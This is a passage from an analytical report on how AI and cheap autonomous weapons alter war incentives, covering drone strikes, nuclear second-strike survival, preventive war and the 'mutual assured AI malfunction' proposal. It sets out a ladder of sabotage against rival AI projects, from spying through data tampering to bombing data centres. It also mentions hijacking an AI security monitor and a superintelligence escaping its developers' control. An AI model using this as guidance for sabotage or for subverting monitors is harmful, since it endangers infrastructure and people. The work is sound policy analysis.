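The actual use of drones is stronger evidence that cheaper force changes what governments do. According to Walsh and Schulzke, the United States never launched more than four drone strikes a year in Pakistan before 2008, but launched about 36 that year and 122 in 2010. The United States was not at war with Pakistan, and it seems very unlikely that it would have sent soldiers on 122 raids there in a year. However, the targets were militants, and Pakistan's government had authorised at least one of the strikes. The campaign shows that cheaper weapons can make small attacks routine, but it provides little evidence about whether they lead one state to attack another.

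In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about military uses of AI. Support was lower for lethal uses and for more autonomous machines. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. A government that let machines decide whom to kill might therefore lose some of the political benefit of fewer casualties.

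Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military use, not less as they had expected, perhaps because some thought it would be dangerous for their country to go without it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which support did not differ significantly between using the weapons against a terrorist group and using them against an aggressive state. Neither study shows that people would support starting a war because their country had such weapons.

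### How the weaker side can raise the cost again

A state that fights with machines may lose few people at first but more as the war goes on. Gartzke argues that its weaker opponent, with no soldiers to kill on the battlefield, must either give in or find other people to harm. The opponent may attack the stronger state's leaders, allies or civilians, so automation could lead to more terrorism and more bombing of cities.

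The weaker side also has a reason to hold out. A state that risks only machines gives little sign that it cares enough about the dispute to risk more. Its opponent may therefore hope to drive it out by killing a few of its people, as the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid did in Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans led President Clinton to withdraw. Gartzke expects cheaper fighting to make conflicts more frequent but less decisive. A state that has lost all its robots can build more instead of surrendering.

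In the opening example, A would have no reason to attack if B could impose another 8 in costs by striking A's cities and ports, because war would again be worth only 85 to A. But the threat of retaliation prevents war only if A's leaders foresee it. If they plan for a cost of 2 and learn the true cost only after attacking, B's retaliation makes the war worse without having prevented it. Iran has used cheap drones to impose such costs on American forces since February 2026.

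According to Re: Russia (2023), Russian planners hoped before the invasion of Ukraine that large numbers of cheap robots would make expensive American weapons uneconomical. They planned for robotic systems to make up 30% of Russia's weapons by 2025. Such robots can also be useful to an attacker. Marcinek and Han (2023), in *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, suggest that sharing defences against drones could deny Russia opportunities to use its own drones.

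Whether cheap weapons favour attack or defence may depend on how many each side has. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growing investment by the two sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. As both sides start to search software more, the attacker may find flaws that the defender has missed, but with enough searching the defender can find and repair nearly all of them. Cheap AI could therefore make attacks easier for a few years and harder after that. But attacks may stay easier against a defender that cannot afford the same investment or cannot install its repairs quickly.

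### Sabotage in place of war

Cheaper force might also lead states to choose smaller attacks instead of war. In the opening example, A gains 3 by going to war. If sabotage could bring A something worth 5 at a cost of 1, A would gain 4 and prefer sabotage.

Kanniainen uses a similar argument to explain why no conventional war followed Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 and built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. In Kanniainen's model, a country needs conventional weapons to take the prize, but in this case the damage to the plant may have been a sufficient prize. However, sabotage cannot win territory, and it may only postpone a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran openly in 2026.

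Sabotage is especially likely to replace war when both sides have nuclear weapons. The U.S. Army's *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence* applies the stability-instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons make major war so unlikely that states feel freer to attack each other in smaller ways. It notes that American cyber forces constantly operate against their largest opponents, most of which have nuclear weapons, while other forces prepare for a conflict that may never come. Cheaper cyber tools would probably lead to more such operations between nuclear powers. States without nuclear weapons have less protection, so the same fall in cost makes them more attractive targets for both sabotage and invasion.

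## How far an AI lead could carry a state against armed opponents

A weaker state can often inflict heavy losses on an attacker even if it cannot win the war. Some writers believe that a large enough lead in AI would remove this ability. The leading state would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no rival or coalition could resist it. In the bargaining model, it would be certain to win with almost no losses, so it would reject any settlement that gave it less than everything it wanted.

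### How a small lead might become decisive

A state that uses AI to speed up its AI research can turn a lead of months into one of years, provided its rivals do not get the same boost. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) adds that models have tended to get better at mathematics, programming and writing at the same time. If this continues, the first state to reach one important threshold will also be the first to reach many others.

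The lead then has to produce military power. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked US senators to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to one million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Mitre warned that AGI might give a large advantage to the first state to obtain a "decisive wonder weapon". In the paper behind this testimony, Mitre and Joel Predd add that AI could also shift the global balance of power less suddenly, by changing whole economies and armed forces.

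To illustrate how fast military science might move, Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040. The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first went to sea, sensors would already be fifty years ahead of the level expected at the end of its service.

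Military power might also jump suddenly after a small improvement in AI planning. Pruet and colleagues describe traps, moves that look attractive but turn out badly only many steps later, as can happen when an army reorganises its supplies. Suppose the harm appears after twelve steps. A commander whose AI can reliably plan ten steps ahead may walk into the trap, while an enemy whose AI can plan thirteen steps ahead can set it. Planning eleven steps ahead would not help the first commander, but planning twelve would reveal the trap.

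In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues considered it an open question whether AI could make the kind of surprising discovery that upsets a military balance, such as a new way to break encryption. Mythos's attack on HAWK that July is good evidence that AI can, at least in fields where researchers need only a computer. Most weapons also need factories and test ranges. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact will depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

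### Numbers against quality

One test of the argument is whether better AI would reliably win a conventional war. The RAND report by Burdette and six colleagues divides warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains their reasoning on each.

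Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War, can be used to weigh quantity against quality. Under this law, a force's strength equals the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose 300 autonomous jets, each with nine times the killing power of a drone, meet 950 cheaper drones. If a force's strength is the killing power of each aircraft times the square of their number, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. The nine-to-one ratio comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled it. The RAND researchers think no state is likely to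 get a larger advantage in quality over a sophisticated opponent.

They also estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. For the same money, a state could buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, enough under the square law to offset a 22-to-one advantage in quality. The law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. If only a few can fight at once, quality matters much more.

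A state with better AI could therefore lose to one with more factories. The state with better AI could also build cheap robots, and it would be hardest to resist if AI made its factories more productive as well. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that AGI may matter most militarily for a state that uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient. He doubts that AGI alone could achieve this, because thousands of people in government and industry would first have to agree on how to reorganise their work.

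### Hiding, command and cyber defence

An army with better AI could combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than its enemy, but the enemy can use AI to hide. RAND researchers describe a "fog of war machine", software that directs swarms of decoys, produces fake radio traffic and times troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. It might also reveal some real forces on purpose to make the rest of the picture more confusing.

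They point out that combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is weaker support than it sounds, because computers often find good enough answers to NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes. Their other argument, that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have, is stronger. A defender who hides a tank from the attacker's sensors doesn't need a better AI than the attacker's.

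Lack of information also limits how far one brilliant AI could replace an army's commanders, because front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not. The RAND report therefore predicts that armies will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. The report advises the US military to seek uses of AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience" (quoted in MIT Security Studies Program, 2026). A weaker state could also use AI in most of these ways.

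In cyberspace, the RAND researchers expect AI to help defenders by writing software with fewer flaws. They add that an intruder who took over a network's AI security monitor might gain access to everything it guards. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI could end that shortage. Both could be right at different times, because armies will run old software for years and repairs lag behind the discovery of flaws, as they did with those that Mythos found. A state leading in AI would have its best opportunity to attack before defenders replaced or repaired that software.

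### Why brilliant plans still fail

Even an AI that always chose the best plan would sometimes lose. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, explains that enemies in war learn to be unpredictable, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two roads to guard, an attacker who reasons perfectly still runs into the defenders half the time. If the defender picks one of four roads at random, the attacker gets through three times out of four but can never be sure of doing so.

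Famous victories were often gambles. In 1940 German forces deceived the French and British about where the main attack would come and broke through the Ardennes. If the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner and sent troops there, they could have encircled the attackers. Weisiger argues that an AGI might find the best available gamble, but that the gamble could still fail. He also expects the first military AGIs to have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

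Greater speed has limits too. An AGI might direct swarms of drones faster than any human could, but in Ukraine both sides have responded to drones with jammers and simple nets. Modern firepower also destroys equipment quickly, so Weisiger concludes that an army with AGI could fight only as fast as its factories replaced what it lost. Much of the benefit of speed would come well before AGI, so an advanced opponent with ordinary AI would already have some of it.

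Weisiger thinks cyber operations are the area where AGI is most likely to far outperform people. Even there, defenders can keep important systems air-gapped, which means disconnected from outside networks. Stuxnet did reach control computers at Natanz that had no internet connection, but an attacker could not rely on crossing an air gap at the moment a war began.

Fearon expects that if several states had AGI, it would favour the defender in most ground wars, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory and better surveillance and targeting make that more dangerous. He also thinks the risk of hidden intrusions could make both sides more cautious, because commanders would not know whether their own systems would work. But if only one state could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's, it might be far more dangerous, at least for a while.

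### Which opponents remain exposed

These limits protect capable armies much better than weak ones. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between armies that use it well and those that do not. The Iraq War, which began in 2003, had already shown that an unprepared army should not fight an elite one in a conventional war. Drones later helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, which Fearon cites as an example of what early users of a new technology can gain. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) lists Iran, Gaza, Ukraine and Venezuela as places where armed forces have used AI in operations.

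The most exposed states have no nuclear weapons, no nuclear-armed ally and no modern defences. But a state that can easily defeat such an opponent may still not get what it wants. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, yet it could not establish the kind of government it wanted in either. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would solve this problem, because no message is persuasive enough to make people act against their core interests. People who suspected that a foreign AI had written the propaganda might resist even harder.

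This obstacle matters less to an attacker with limited aims. A state that wants to destroy a laboratory or kill an enemy commander does not have to govern anyone afterwards. An AI lead over a weak state is therefore more useful for raids and punishment than for conquest.

A nuclear power's forces abroad may also be exposed. In Fearon's example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start. Chinese missiles already threaten those forces. The United States could protect its forces by dispersing and hiding its own missiles, but this would take time, so even a short Chinese lead could matter.

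### Why retaliation is hard to rule out

Conquering a nuclear power would require much more. A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Suppose state A has a 95% chance of taking a territory worth 100 from state B, but would lose 5,000 if B struck its cities with nuclear weapons. Even a 2% chance of that strike gives A an expected loss of 100, which exceeds its expected gain of 95.

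Fearon compares war between major powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. With nuclear weapons, it becomes more like an auction in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States is richer and has more firepower, but it has not persuaded North Korea to give them up.

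To escape this auction, a state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either. A defender can toss coins to decide where to hide weapons or which routes they take, and an AI cannot predict the tosses without information it has no way to get. An attacker would also have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of machines and people would have to work as planned in an operation nobody could rehearse under real conditions.

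Simple arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose a defender has 100 hidden weapons, and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, regardless of what happens to the others:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that none survives | Average number surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | under 0.01% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

In practice, a single mistake could save many weapons at once, for example if the attacker's AI failed to recognize one kind of decoy. The attacker would also not know which row of the table applied. An AI might calculate a 99.99% chance of success against each weapon, but its simulations would rest on assumptions that only a real attack could test. A temporary intrusion would not be enough either. A state that shut down a rival's launch systems through its computers would still have to destroy the weapons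 or overthrow the government before the rival restored those systems.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a detailed case that AI could overcome these obstacles. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and expects AI to cut the cost of developing and building military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford several huge projects at once.

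Radar satellites can, in certain conditions, detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers might find even stationary submarines down to 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines the satellites found.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment are more sceptical. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that the search for submarines would cover tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that blocks most radar signals. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. A defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous.

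The United States tracked Soviet submarines quite well between the 1960s and the 1980s. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Yet the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear arsenal. Fearon mentions a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

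China and Russia also keep nuclear missiles on trucks, which are probably easier for AI to find. Radar works on land, and intelligence agencies already have many pictures of the trucks, some from military parades. AI could use these pictures to search satellite images for the trucks and greatly reduce the area an attacker would need to strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that the defender could cover roads with nets, build decoys, drive the trucks faster or shoot down satellites in a crisis. Most of these measures require no advanced AI. If the attacker could not tell trucks from decoys, nine decoys for every truck would multiply its targets by ten.

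### Command networks and missile defence

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American nuclear command network includes more than 150 systems, such as satellites, radars and command centres. Winter-Levy thinks AI-assisted hacking is the most plausible way to disrupt such a network, but that the disruption would mainly give the attacker time to attack the weapons themselves. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over the warning systems outright, but thinks a model like Mythos might find ways to confuse or delay them.

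The attacker could not test its program on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. Some states have also prepared to retaliate even if their command centres no longer work. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

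Missile defence would let an attacker survive a few mistakes. Missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China fly at 20 times the speed of sound and arrive in about 30 minutes. In that time, a defence must tell the warheads from decoys and hit them. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

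Pimpale expects AI to change the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can defeat the defence cheaply by building more missiles. If AI reduced the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defence would win the arms race. The leading state could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

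That example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in military costs. A tenfold fall would make an interceptor cost as much as the missile it had to stop, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. Pimpale's figures for two American rocket companies show that research and development and office work make up between half and 70% of their spending, so even if AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A larger fall would require much cheaper parts and manufacturing, which Pimpale expects but cannot yet demonstrate.

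A rival can also deliver nuclear weapons without flying them through the defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly in response to American missile defence. Fearon adds that a desperate state might hide small bombs inside its enemy's territory in advance. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try to stop them, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields.

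### When an imperfect strike might be tempting

Many scholars think that reducing a rival's arsenal by 90% would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long held instead that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, a view called damage limitation. On this view, AI could make American threats more credible even without guaranteeing a perfect strike. Fearon's argument is weaker against this limited aim, because an attacker who accepts some retaliation doesn't need to destroy every weapon.

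Pimpale also thinks AI could make leaders less reluctant to use nuclear weapons. More accurate missiles could destroy their targets with smaller warheads, perhaps killing tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. But fewer deaths in the target country would not reduce the damage that any surviving missiles did to the attacker. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when no other country had nuclear weapons, partly because American leaders did not want to start another war and thought the public would object.

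Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that second-strike capabilities will probably survive, but that protecting them could itself be dangerous. States might build more warheads, drive their missile trucks faster or let junior officers launch weapons, all of which would increase the risk of an accident. Major powers are already doing something similar, though not only because of AI. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

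### A lead of months and projects of years

Progress in 2026 strengthens the case for a decisive advantage much more where it rests on software than where it rests on military hardware. AI became far better at finding software flaws, attacking cryptography and doing AI research, but these gains have not yet produced fleets of underwater drones or a shield of interceptors. According to Pimpale, the United States will not launch the first satellite of its planned radar constellation until 2028.

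Suppose such projects take eight years and the rival's AI is eight months behind. Unless the gap widens, the rival will match the leader's starting AI after eight months, with more than seven years of the projects left. It will also be able to see the satellites being launched. To disarm a major nuclear power, the leader would therefore need AI research to widen its lead to years, and AI would also have to shorten construction greatly. Today's lag between American and Chinese models is too short to give this kind of advantage by itself.

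Advantages that need only software are more worrying. Winter-Levy notes that the United States could use AI to get far more out of the satellite images and signals it already collects, and could gain a temporary advantage before its rivals knew they had to respond. The danger depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened state adapts. Mythos and the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 suggest that AI capabilities can jump within months, while armed forces usually take years to change their equipment and procedures.

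Fearon wrote before these advances, but most of his argument does not depend on AI being weak. Better models would not let a state predict a coin toss or rehearse a nuclear war. He proposes protecting launch orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The weaknesses that AI companies found in late 2026 make ordinary encryption look less reliable, but they do not help anyone guess a random code that exists only on paper.

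Current evidence that an AI lead makes weak states easier to attack is much stronger than evidence that it would let a state disarm Russia or China. A very rapid acceleration of AI research could change this, and Lalwani urges governments to take that possibility seriously even if they think it unlikely. Leaders may also act before anyone knows whether an AI lead is decisive. A state may attack because it wrongly believes its lead is decisive, and its rivals may strike first because they fear that it is.

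### Smaller attacks under a nuclear ceiling

If nuclear retaliation remains possible, the stability-instability paradox implies that an AI lead may encourage smaller attacks, such as sabotage, support for a proxy force or the seizure of a disputed island. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, traces the paradox to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who argued in 1961 that a more stable nuclear balance makes the overall balance less stable at lower levels of violence.

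Scholars explain this behaviour in two ways. In the red-line model, a small attack is fairly safe, and leaders attack below a certain level because they believe nuclear weapons will stop the conflict from going further. In the brinkmanship model, leaders know that a small conflict could get out of control, and they use this shared danger to force concessions.

An AI lead fits either explanation. It could make sabotage cheaper, drone attacks more accurate and small pieces of territory easier to take, and the victim would rarely care enough about such losses to threaten nuclear war. In Fearon's auction, the weaker side outbids the stronger one only when it cares more about the stake. A leading state could therefore press its advantage on many minor issues while avoiding those its rival considers vital. Under the paradox, the weaker state has the same freedom, so it might use cyberattacks or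 proxies against a stronger rival that cannot safely invade it.

Leaders may misjudge which issues are vital. Johnson rejects the idea that nuclear weapons reliably limit escalation, and uses fictional wars over Taiwan to show how AI weapons might lead to an unintended nuclear explosion. Faster systems leave people less time to understand and stop an incident. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that speed and autonomy make it harder to promise restraint, because a government may be unable to halt an attack after its opponent gives in.

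Johnson's scenarios show how such a war could happen but don't establish how likely it is. The evidence for the paradox is also limited. Most case studies concern the United States and the Soviet Union or India and Pakistan, and states may build nuclear weapons because they already fight each other. There has been no war between two nuclear powers that both relied heavily on AI.

The paradox also depends on both sides being sure they can retaliate. If an AI lead cast doubt on the weaker side's ability to do so, the effect Snyder described would reverse. Minor clashes would become more frightening, because either government might think that striking first was safer than waiting. Both might avoid small provocations, but any clash that did occur would be more likely to lead to nuclear war.

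## Why the weaker side may strike first

A state that expects a rival's AI to one day threaten its nuclear forces may prefer to fight while those forces still work. A state without nuclear weapons may reason the same way when a neighbour starts to build an army of cheap robots. Either state may attack without expecting an easy victory, as long as it believes that war now would leave it better off than anything it could get once its rival is stronger.

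A state may strike first even if both sides agree exactly about their present and future strength. They may fail to reach a deal because the rising state cannot bind itself to treat the other well later. Fearon explained how this commitment problem can lead to preventive war in the same 1995 article that set out the bargaining range.

### A promise that would expire

Suppose states A and B have something worth 1 to divide this year and something else worth 1 to divide next year. B now has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the winner would get both. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War this year is therefore worth 1.1 to B (60% of 2, minus 0.1).

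A is developing AI that will raise its chance of winning a war from 40% to 90% by next year. War would then be worth nothing to B (a 10% chance of winning 1, minus 0.1), so A could demand everything and B would give in. The most A can offer B now is this year's whole unit, worth 1.0. B expects 1.1 from going to war now, so it attacks.

A better deal would give B everything this year and 0.2 next year. B would get 1.2 in total and A would get 0.8, which is more than the 0.7 that war is worth to A. But B knows that A will have no reason to hand over the 0.2 next year.

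If A's chance of winning were going to rise to only 70%, B could still expect 0.2 from a war next year, and A would have to leave B at least that much. B could then get 1.2 by waiting, so it would not attack.

| A's chance of winning next year | Cost of war to B | B's gain from war now | B's gain from waiting, at best | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Waits |
| 80% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Either |
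| 90% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Attacks |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Waits |

The threshold in this example is 80%, twice A's present chance of winning. Making war slightly more damaging does not change the threshold, because B would suffer the damage whether it fought now or later. Enough damage prevents the attack, as in the last row, and a nuclear war would do far more damage than that.

### Speed, duration and doubt

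The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the two states have something worth 1 to divide in each of four years, and A's chance of winning a war rises from 40% to 70%. If the whole rise comes after the first year, B can expect 2.3 from war now and at most 1.8 from waiting, so it attacks. If A instead gains ten percentage points a year, B will still be fairly strong next year, so waiting is worth up to 2.4. A can keep the peace by offering B generous terms each year, even though A ends up as strong as it does when the rise is sudden.

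Economic growth usually changes the balance of power in small steps of this kind, but AI that sped up AI research might change it in one large step. That possibility worries people who study preventive war.

B may also doubt that the shift will happen. The longer a rival's advantage would last, the less certain a government has to be before it attacks. In the two-year example, suppose A's project will either raise its chance of winning to 90% or achieve nothing. B then attacks only if it thinks the project has more than an 80% chance of success. If the stakes last five years and A would keep its advantage throughout, the threshold falls to 20%.

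Leads in AI have so far lasted months, so a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has little reason to go to war. But a government might act against a rival's project that it thought would probably fail, if the project's success would put it at a permanent disadvantage.

### Which states fear decline

B was the stronger state at the start of the example. A state has a motive for preventive war when it expects to become weaker, and it may be well ahead when it attacks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND list conditions that make such an attack more likely. The state must expect a large shift in power that would leave it exposed to a hostile rival, and it must believe that force could stop its decline without unacceptable losses. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study implies that a state is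 more likely to attack another's AGI programme if it is in the lead and believes the technology is immensely powerful.

Some American analysts already discuss this option. *Superpowers and AGI*, a paper by Jacob Stokes published in August 2026 by CNAS, a Washington think tank, considers what the United States should do if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first. Stokes writes that the US government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. Such strikes might come before China had built AGI. Because the United States is ahead in AI today, this would be a preventive attack by the leader.

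States that are already far behind have less reason to attack. If B had only a 5% chance of winning now, a war over five years' stakes would be worth 0.15 to it, and almost any peaceful settlement would be better. The motive for preventive war comes from expecting a large gap in the future, and the danger is greatest when the state that fears decline still has some chance of winning.

### Power shifts that a rival cannot see

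In the example, A grows stronger whatever B does, but real governments and companies choose whether to build data centres and train models, so a rival can threaten to attack unless they stop. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied such deliberate shifts in power in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, the threat of preventive war deters a project that would greatly change the balance of power, provided the rival can detect the project. If the project would change the balance only a little, the rival lets it go ahead. War becomes possible when the effect would be large but the rival cannot reliably tell whether the project exists.

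Suppose A and B split each year's unit 40 to 60, in line with their power, and do not renegotiate this year. A can start a secret project that would give it a 90% chance of winning next year. Over the two years, A gets 0.8 without the project, 1.4 with it if B never finds out, and an expected 0.7 if B finds out and attacks. The threat of attack therefore deters A only if B has at least an 86% chance of discovering the project.

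B gets 1.1 from attacking at once. If it waits, it gets 1.2 if A has no project and 0.6 if A has one that B fails to discover. B therefore prefers to attack if it thinks the chance that A has a project is greater than one in six, so it may attack a state that has none. Debs and Monteiro use this reasoning to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the United States went to war over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

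A government can see only part of a rival's AI work. It can spot a new data centre but cannot tell whether the machines inside are used to serve customers or to design a better AI.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for keeping the peace during an AI race relies on the threat of preventive attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

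The main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state has two reasons to fear a rival's project to build it. If the rival kept control of the AI, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the rival lost control, the AI could endanger every country. A state that trusted its rival's intentions might therefore still want to stop a reckless project.

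Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly open attacks. The first step is spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings. The second is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often. If that is not enough, the attacker may openly use cyberattacks to disable a data centre's cooling system or nearby power plants, and then bomb them. The last step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

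They argue that nobody can reliably protect a large AI project from every kind of attack. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Spies and hackers could still reach the people and software inside. A state that expects such attacks should conclude that a bid for dominance would fail, and so not attempt one.

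Covert sabotage might also replace war. In the two-year example, suppose sabotage has an even chance of keeping A's odds of winning at 40%. If A still gives B the whole of this year's unit, B can expect 1.25 minus any losses from the sabotage, compared with 1.1 from war. B would therefore choose sabotage unless those losses, including the risk that A would retaliate, exceeded 0.15.

MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state must be ready to attack first, against a rival that may not have harmed anyone. If its threat fails to deter the rival, it must either carry out a preventive attack or accept the outcome it feared.

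### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Researchers at RAND and at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US research group, doubt that these threats would work as planned. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine the proposal and the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates RAND's main objections, which are that the threat is not credible, intelligence about rival projects is unreliable, and no clear threshold exists for an attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of IAPS express their doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

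For MAIM to work, a state has to discover a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about projects that fully automate AI research, with perhaps 10,000 copies of an AI each working 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made AI progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A rival that learned of the project six months late would have missed the equivalent of five years of progress at the old speed.

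Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the office messaging program Slack. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, also thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state spies. The detection objection is therefore weaker for commercial projects than for a secret government project on an isolated network, which is the kind a rival would have most reason to fear.

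Even with good intelligence, a state would have to decide when to act. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI takes over research gradually. The success rate of OpenAI's research agents doubled during 2026 without crossing any threshold that governments had agreed on. If a state acts too early, other countries will see an attack on ordinary research, but if it waits for clearer evidence, its rival may become too strong to stop.

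Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the grounds for each claim in the argument for MAIM. Proponents argue that great powers will fear a rival's superintelligence and will therefore attack its data centres and power supplies. The second claim is less plausible than the first, because a government that was afraid might instead build its own AI faster, steal the rival's model or negotiate.

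Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the victim of secret sabotage may blame bad luck, because the results of training a large model are hard to predict. This protects the attacker from retaliation, but a victim that does not know about the attack has no reason to abandon its project. Open attacks make the threat clear but are more likely to lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a wider war. That would reduce misunderstandings, but the victim might still retaliate even if it knew the attack was limited.

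Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. A company can restart training from a saved copy or move the work to another data centre. The attacker would then have to attack again, when the victim would be looking for intruders. If the victim's AI were improving the victim's cyber defences, the attacker would become less able to interfere as its need to do so grew. This gives the weaker side a reason to attack early, while it can still get in, even if it does not yet know how dangerous the project is.

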